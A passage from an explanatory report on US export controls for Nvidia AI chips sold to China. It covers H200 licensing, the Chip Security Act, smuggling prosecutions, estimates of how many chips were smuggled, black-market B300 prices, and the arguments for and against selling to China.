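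Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips across several data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Nvidia's location-tracking software is optional, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology said that location verification appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips. If that is still true, location verification does not cover the H200, the main chip that BIS licenses for China.

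The chip industry has been less willing to accept compulsory checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

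Foster said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to a request to confirm his account. Still, the existence of Fleet Intelligence strongly suggests that a rough, country-level check is feasible. The association's stronger argument is that nobody has tested such checks against smugglers trying to defeat them.

### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that supporters moved in July to put the act in the annual defense bill with two other chip measures, and that Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on December 3, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves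 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense bill on December 8. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act has a good chance of becoming law.

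The law's effect on H200 sales would depend on its details, and the December text may differ from the version Huizenga offered in June. Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days to recommend methods to Congress and a year to require them. It could choose different methods for different regions and companies, so the law would not necessarily make every chip answer pings. Commerce could not use the law to require a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It could waive the requirements if they burdened American competitiveness too much and other conditions were met.

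The June version of the bill targets chips that someone has "illegally diverted" to a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A licensed H200 is in China legally, so a check that only confirms the country would not detect its owner later giving it to a barred user. Commerce would have to choose audits or another method that identifies the site. The requirement would also apply only to chips that someone exports, reexports or transfers after the rules take effect. If the bill became law in December 2026, the rules would take effect around the end of 2027, and they would not cover the H200s that Nvidia has already delivered to China unless their owners moved or sold them after that.

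## Whether licensed sales curb smuggling or give it cover

Morrison Foerster predicted that licensing would increase "enforcement pressure", meaning pressure on officials to stop people from getting around the rules. But a Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally may have less reason to pay a smuggler for one. If legal sales drew most buyers away from the black market, officials would have less smuggling to stop, which could offset some of that pressure.

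### Why officials might pursue smugglers harder

Smuggled chips avoid all the conditions the government attaches to a license. Nobody pays the 25 percent tariff on them, no American laboratory tests them, and the buyer doesn't disclose who will use them. Smuggling cost the Treasury no revenue under a ban, but now the government loses money whenever a smuggled H200 replaces a licensed one. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to less than $3.3 billion by late October 2026, so a 25 percent share would be at most about $825 million, more than three times BIS's budget for fiscal 2026. BIS doesn't keep that money, though, so its agents have no budgetary reason to protect it.

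The license conditions give officials a better reason to curb smuggling. Commerce can threaten to revoke a buyer's license if the buyer rents its chips to a military contractor, but the threat is weak if the buyer can find replacements on the black market. Officials who want the conditions to work have to keep smuggled chips scarce and expensive.

Smuggling also hurts companies that obey the rules. A licensed buyer waits for approval, bears the cost of the tariff and reports its remote users, while a competitor may get the same chip from a smuggler without doing any of this. Nvidia has less reason to object, because it normally gets paid for chips that smugglers later divert. It could even benefit from smuggling under the 50 percent cap. If a front company in Florida buys H200s and says it will use them in the United States, Nvidia would presumably count them as American sales, and every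 two of them would let it legally export one more H200 to China. But Nvidia risks penalties and stricter rules if smuggling becomes too widespread.

In April 2026, the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal wrote that the loosening of H200 controls and the tougher enforcement were "running simultaneously and in the same direction". This observation about timing doesn't show that licensing caused the tougher enforcement.

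Licensing may also have raised the pressure by alarming Congress, a mechanism the lawyers did not describe. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to tighten export controls through three bills by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, which McGuire thinks would prevent "future backsliding". Lawmakers would have less reason to legislate if they trusted the administration not to approve such sales. But the Megaspeed scandal also gave them reason to act, so it is hard to say how much the H200 decision contributed.

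### Whether the H200 approval weakens prosecutions

The opposite argument is that a government that allows a chip to be sold to China will struggle to persuade a court that exporting it is a grave threat. The Justice Department faced this problem on the day it announced Operation Gatekeeper. Its prosecutors in Texas said in their press release that exporting the H100 and H200 to China was "strictly prohibited". Hours later, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The Wire China pointed out that many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

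Two of the men charged, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, have pleaded not guilty. Lawyers for one of them argued that more information about Trump's deliberations with Nvidia and China might prove their client's innocence, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In early June 2026, Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered DOJ to give the defense unpublished White House material on the policy, reasoning that the president and DOJ together make up the branch that prosecutes. He had indicated earlier that failing to produce the material would justify dismissing the case.

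DOJ replied that the communications were privileged and asked the judge to reconsider. Hoyt withdrew the demand on June 15, the day the trial was due to start, and postponed the trial. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported that he now accepted DOJ had met its duty to disclose evidence. The argument has complicated a major prosecution but has not defeated it.

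The prosecutors have the better legal position. They say nobody had a license for these exports in 2025, and a court has to apply the rules in force at the time. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at DOJ, told Bloomberg Tax that prosecutors might need a Commerce licensing officer to explain to the jury that Trump's comments hadn't changed the policy then. Another former prosecutor, Aaron Zelinsky, thought the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls".

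Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant knew the export was unlawful, which may be harder for exports after January 2026. A small reseller who ships H200s to China under accurate paperwork could now claim to have heard that the president allowed it, though BIS could still fine the reseller for being careless. That defense would fail for most of the people DOJ has charged so far, because someone who thinks an export is legal has no reason to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company or to fill a warehouse with dummy servers.

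Governments often license a dangerous product, such as explosives, and prosecute people who sell it without a license. Licensing quarries to use explosives does not make smuggling them harmless. The comparison works for chips if licensing keeps them from dangerous users. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Chinese military was to use the Gatekeeper chips, a use that the January 2026 rule would still forbid. Prosecutors would have a harder time convincing a jury of the danger if the smuggled chips had gone to an internet company that later got a license for the same model of chip.

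### What a licensed and a smuggled H200 might cost

A Chinese company that can get either licensed or smuggled chips will compare the total burden of each. If it buys licensed chips, it pays their price and the tariff, must comply with the license conditions, and bears any losses from waiting. If it buys smuggled chips, it pays the smuggler's price, risks losing them to seizure, and gets no support from the manufacturer.

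All the figures in this example are invented, except the 25 percent tariff rate, and the seller passes the whole tariff on to the buyer:

| Cost per chip | Licensed | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $30,000 | $36,000 |
| Tariff | $7,500 | None |
| Compliance | $1,500 | None |
| Delay | $3,000 | None |
| Expected loss from seizure | None | $4,000 |
| No warranty or repairs | None | $3,000 |
| Total | $42,000 | $43,000 |

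The seizure figure assumes that the buyer pays in advance and that customs officers seize one chip in ten. The buyer then pays for ten chips to receive nine, so each chip that arrives costs

$36,000 ÷ 0.9 = $40,000.

If the smuggler gets paid only on delivery, the risk is already in the smuggler's price, and counting it again would be a mistake.

The licensed chip is $1,000 cheaper here, but small changes reverse the result. The smuggled chip becomes cheaper if officers seize fewer than about 7.7 percent of chips, or if waiting for a license costs the buyer more than $4,000 instead of $3,000. A buyer racing to release a new AI model might pay much more to avoid a delay of several months.

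The tariff, which gives the government its share of legal sales, matters most because it also gives smugglers room to undercut those sales. Without it, the licensed chip would cost $34,500, and a smuggler would have to charge no more than $28,350 to compete, which is less than the $30,000 the smuggler would have to pay for the chip. With the tariff, the smuggler can charge up to $35,100, leaving $5,100 for other costs and profit.

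Enforcement raises the chance of seizure and the price smugglers charge. Licensing and enforcement support each other in this respect, because buyers can turn to legal chips when smuggled ones become expensive.

### Buyers who have no legal alternative

Many buyers have no such choice. A company on the Entity List can't get a licensed H200, and any company that wants Blackwell chips faces a presumption of denial. Nvidia's B300, the newest Blackwell chip to reach the black market in quantity, performs 14,000 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Its TPP is therefore about 56,000, far above the January 2026 rule's ceiling of 21,000.

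Beijing can also block legal sales. When Chinese customs held legal H200s at the border, some Chinese companies turned to the black market for powerful chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. An import restriction that helps Chinese chipmakers can therefore also help smugglers. Even without that restriction, the American cap would leave some demand unmet, since BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies asked to export.

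Licensed sales can also give smuggled H200s some cover. They make smuggled chips harder to tell from legal ones and easier to maintain, because technicians who look after licensed servers could presumably repair smuggled ones too. Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, but a large legal stock would make parts and expertise easier to find.

### The H20 ban of 2025

The closest thing to a test of buyers' behavior came before the H200 decision, when a new license requirement halted sales of the weaker H20 in April 2025. China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by then, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July.

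The Financial Times also found that the black market quieted down in July, after Nvidia said H20 licenses were coming, according to 3DTested's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. Some buyers still sought Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip far more powerful than the H20.

This suggests that a legal chip can draw buyers away from smugglers even when it is much weaker than the smuggled ones. The evidence is thin, because it relies on sellers' descriptions of the market over a few weeks, and buyers may only have paused to see what would happen. Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Epoch AI could not tell whether the black market recovered when legal sales failed to resume.

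### Estimates of how many chips smugglers moved

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers infer the number from the few sellers and cases that become public. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, gives a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a 90 percent confidence range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

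Their method multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. The evidence on vendors comes mainly from journalists. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI followed this approach for its own 2024 estimate, using ranges of 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Because a few vendors may be very large, the model takes the middle of each range as the square root of its two ends multiplied together:

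√(38 × 150) ≈ 75.5 vendors

√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,565 chips per vendor

75.5 × 1,565 ≈ 118,000 chips.

Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which raises the total to about 144,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the wide range of sales per vendor, because reporters can count vendors but rarely see their order books.

The newer study added a second method, which starts with smuggling allegations in indictments and the press. Those cases involve chips with the computing power of about 282,000 Nvidia H100s. The researchers then adjusted for allegations that may be false and for smuggling that nobody detected. The estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling assumed to be detected, since the total is 1.25 times the known amount if that share is 80 percent and ten times the known amount if it is 10 percent.

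Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, building on the CNAS figure.

The later estimates borrow from the CNAS model, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on the list of known cases. The Megaspeed figure comes from the difference between the about 136,000 chips that the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, but nobody has proved it in court.

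All these estimates stop at the end of 2025, before BIS changed its policy, so they can serve only as a baseline, and they are too imprecise for detecting a large change. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. If licensing had halved smuggling in 2026, the new total of 140,000 would still be within the 2025 range.

Epoch AI estimated that Blackwell models made up roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025. A B200 has more than twice the H100's computing power, so Blackwells would account for about 70 percent of the smuggled computing power. Even if licensed H200 sales ended all smuggling of older chips, most of the smuggled computing power would remain, unless buyers who wanted Blackwells settled for H200s.

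The prosecutions involve the same mix of chips. Operation Gatekeeper involved H100s and H200s, and the Super Micro case involved H200s and B200s. Until January 2026, nobody could realistically expect a license for any of these chips, and the alleged conduct in all six American investigations had ended by then. The defendants' customers therefore never had the choice of buying legally that licensing was supposed to give them.

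### Black-market prices before and after the policy change

If licensed H200s had replaced smuggled chips on a large scale, black-market prices would probably have fallen, but they rose sharply. The best-documented prices are for a server with eight B300s, which cost only slightly more in China than in the United States in late 2025. Reuters found that the Chinese price had nearly doubled by April 2026. It had risen further by June, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*.

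Prices then more than doubled again. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, put the price at $2.8 million in early November. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, found offers of up to $3.4 million later that month. In early December, the South China Morning Post reported a price of $3 million, according to 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

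| Date | B300 server in China | In the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About 4 million yuan ($570,000) | About $500,000 | The Standard |
| April 2026 | About 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Nearly $400,000 | Tom's Hardware |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | Not given | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of that | Ferreira |
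| Early December 2026 | $3 million | Not given | 方 |

These are reported prices, some of them only asking prices, and the servers may not have been identical. Downing's figure is for a "rack", which can hold more than one server. But the rise is too large for these differences to explain all of it. In late 2025, the smuggled server cost about 14 percent more than the American one, a smaller markup than the tariff on a licensed H200. By April the markup was about 80 percent, so a legal supply of a comparable chip would have been very attractive.

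The Reuters sources attributed much of the increase to the crackdown that followed the Super Micro charges in March 2026. The Financial Times added that Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own investigations, which disrupted traders' routes. This is good evidence that enforcement made smuggling harder, but not evidence that licensing caused the enforcement.

Demand was also growing, because Chinese technology companies needed more computing power to run their models. A crackdown and rising demand both push up the price, but a crackdown reduces the number of chips that smugglers sell, while rising demand increases it. Without a count of the chips smuggled in 2026, the price can't show how much each contributed. A worldwide memory shortage also made servers more expensive.

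The B300 is a poor guide to the effect of H200 licenses because no one can get a license to sell it. The A100, released in 2020, is a somewhat better guide because it has about a third of the H100's computing power, which puts its TPP far below the January 2026 rule's ceiling. The price of an A100 server roughly tripled between late 2025 and June 2026, to as much as 600,000 yuan, according to the Financial Times. The promise of legal H200s evidently did not relieve the shortage of older chips in those months.

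That is not surprising, because almost no licensed chips had arrived. Nvidia's licensed sales totaled at most 110,000 chips, well under half the number Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2025, and most of those sales came in the quarter that ended on October 25. For most of the year, buyers were reacting to the prospect of a legal supply.

By the time the chips arrived, other policies were also changing. In early November, Downing reported that Nvidia was requiring its cloud partners abroad to reserve 51 percent for non-Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule on remote access followed. B300 rents in China rose almost 10 percent after mid-November, according to 方, while the hourly American rent fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19. A worldwide shortage would probably have raised rents in both countries, so the rule may well have pushed up Chinese rents.

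The rule may also have sent more chips to the black market. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reported that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule was released. Perhaps some data centers sold chips they could no longer rent to Chinese customers. A week later, resellers in Shenzhen said that B300s were out of stock and that buyers had to turn to H200s, H100s and A100s. These reports are hard to reconcile unless the chips sold very quickly or the sellers were advertising stock they didn't have.

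Monthly black-market prices for the H200 would be a better test. If licensing reduces smuggling, the price of a smuggled H200 should fall relative to a B300's soon after a large legal delivery. The deliveries between August and October 2026 might be big enough to show the effect. A researcher would still have to allow for buyers who can't get B300s and buy H200s instead, which pushes the H200's price back up.

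### The arguments over selling to China

Nvidia's case for selling is mostly about American leadership. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), a written statement to the Senate, argues that the United States benefits when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, and that Americans should get the newest chips first and in the largest numbers. The H200 policy fits both principles. On smuggling, Nvidia's best argument is that legal buyers get support and repairs that smugglers can't offer. It told the Financial Times that building data centers from smuggled chips is a "dead-end". But some Chinese buyers pay several times the American price for an unsupported server, so the lack of support evidently doesn't deter them.

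Trump said he approved the H200 because sales to approved customers, under conditions, would "allow for continued strong National Security". The argument is strongest when licensing is compared with the ban as it worked in practice. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing power even under a ban with presumed denials, and the government couldn't identify the buyers. With licensed sales, it at least knows who the buyer is. But this helps only if licensed chips replace smuggled ones. If buyers take both, China gets more computing power and the government learns about only part of it.

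Critics in Congress oppose the sales themselves. Senator Tim Scott said at the December hearing that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's transcript. Senator Elizabeth Warren charged that Jensen Huang and his allies in the administration stood to make money from such sales while the Chinese military could use the technology against Americans. The critics' best argument is that a tariff doesn't change what a chip can do, which is the source of the danger. A ban is also a simpler rule for investigators to enforce.

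CNAS argued that Chinese buyers smuggle American chips because they perform better, are more plentiful and have more mature software than the chips legally available in China. By that reasoning, legal H200 sales should somewhat reduce the incentive to smuggle, though Blackwell chips would keep their advantage over the H200. CNAS also pointed out that smuggling American technology to China had rarely led to penalties, so smugglers would face little risk of punishment whatever BIS licenses.

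McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, described a route that licensing does not affect. Export controls don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List, was one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, according to The New York Times. McGuire thinks Aivres may have kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia put the company on its "do not sell" list. McGuire also faulted Nvidia's checks because Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money.

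The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another think tank, proposed changes that would apply to both licensed and unlicensed trade. Its paper *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends certifying chip distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies, with digital records that are harder to forge. These measures would have made it harder for ALX Solutions to name a freight forwarder as the final buyer. They would do less to stop a server maker's co-founder who knows how the approved system works.

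Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China within two or three years, once newer hardware is available. Some buyers may decide to wait. But a policy that licenses each generation only after a better one appears will always leave the newest chips to smugglers, and Chinese companies have been willing to pay the most for those chips.
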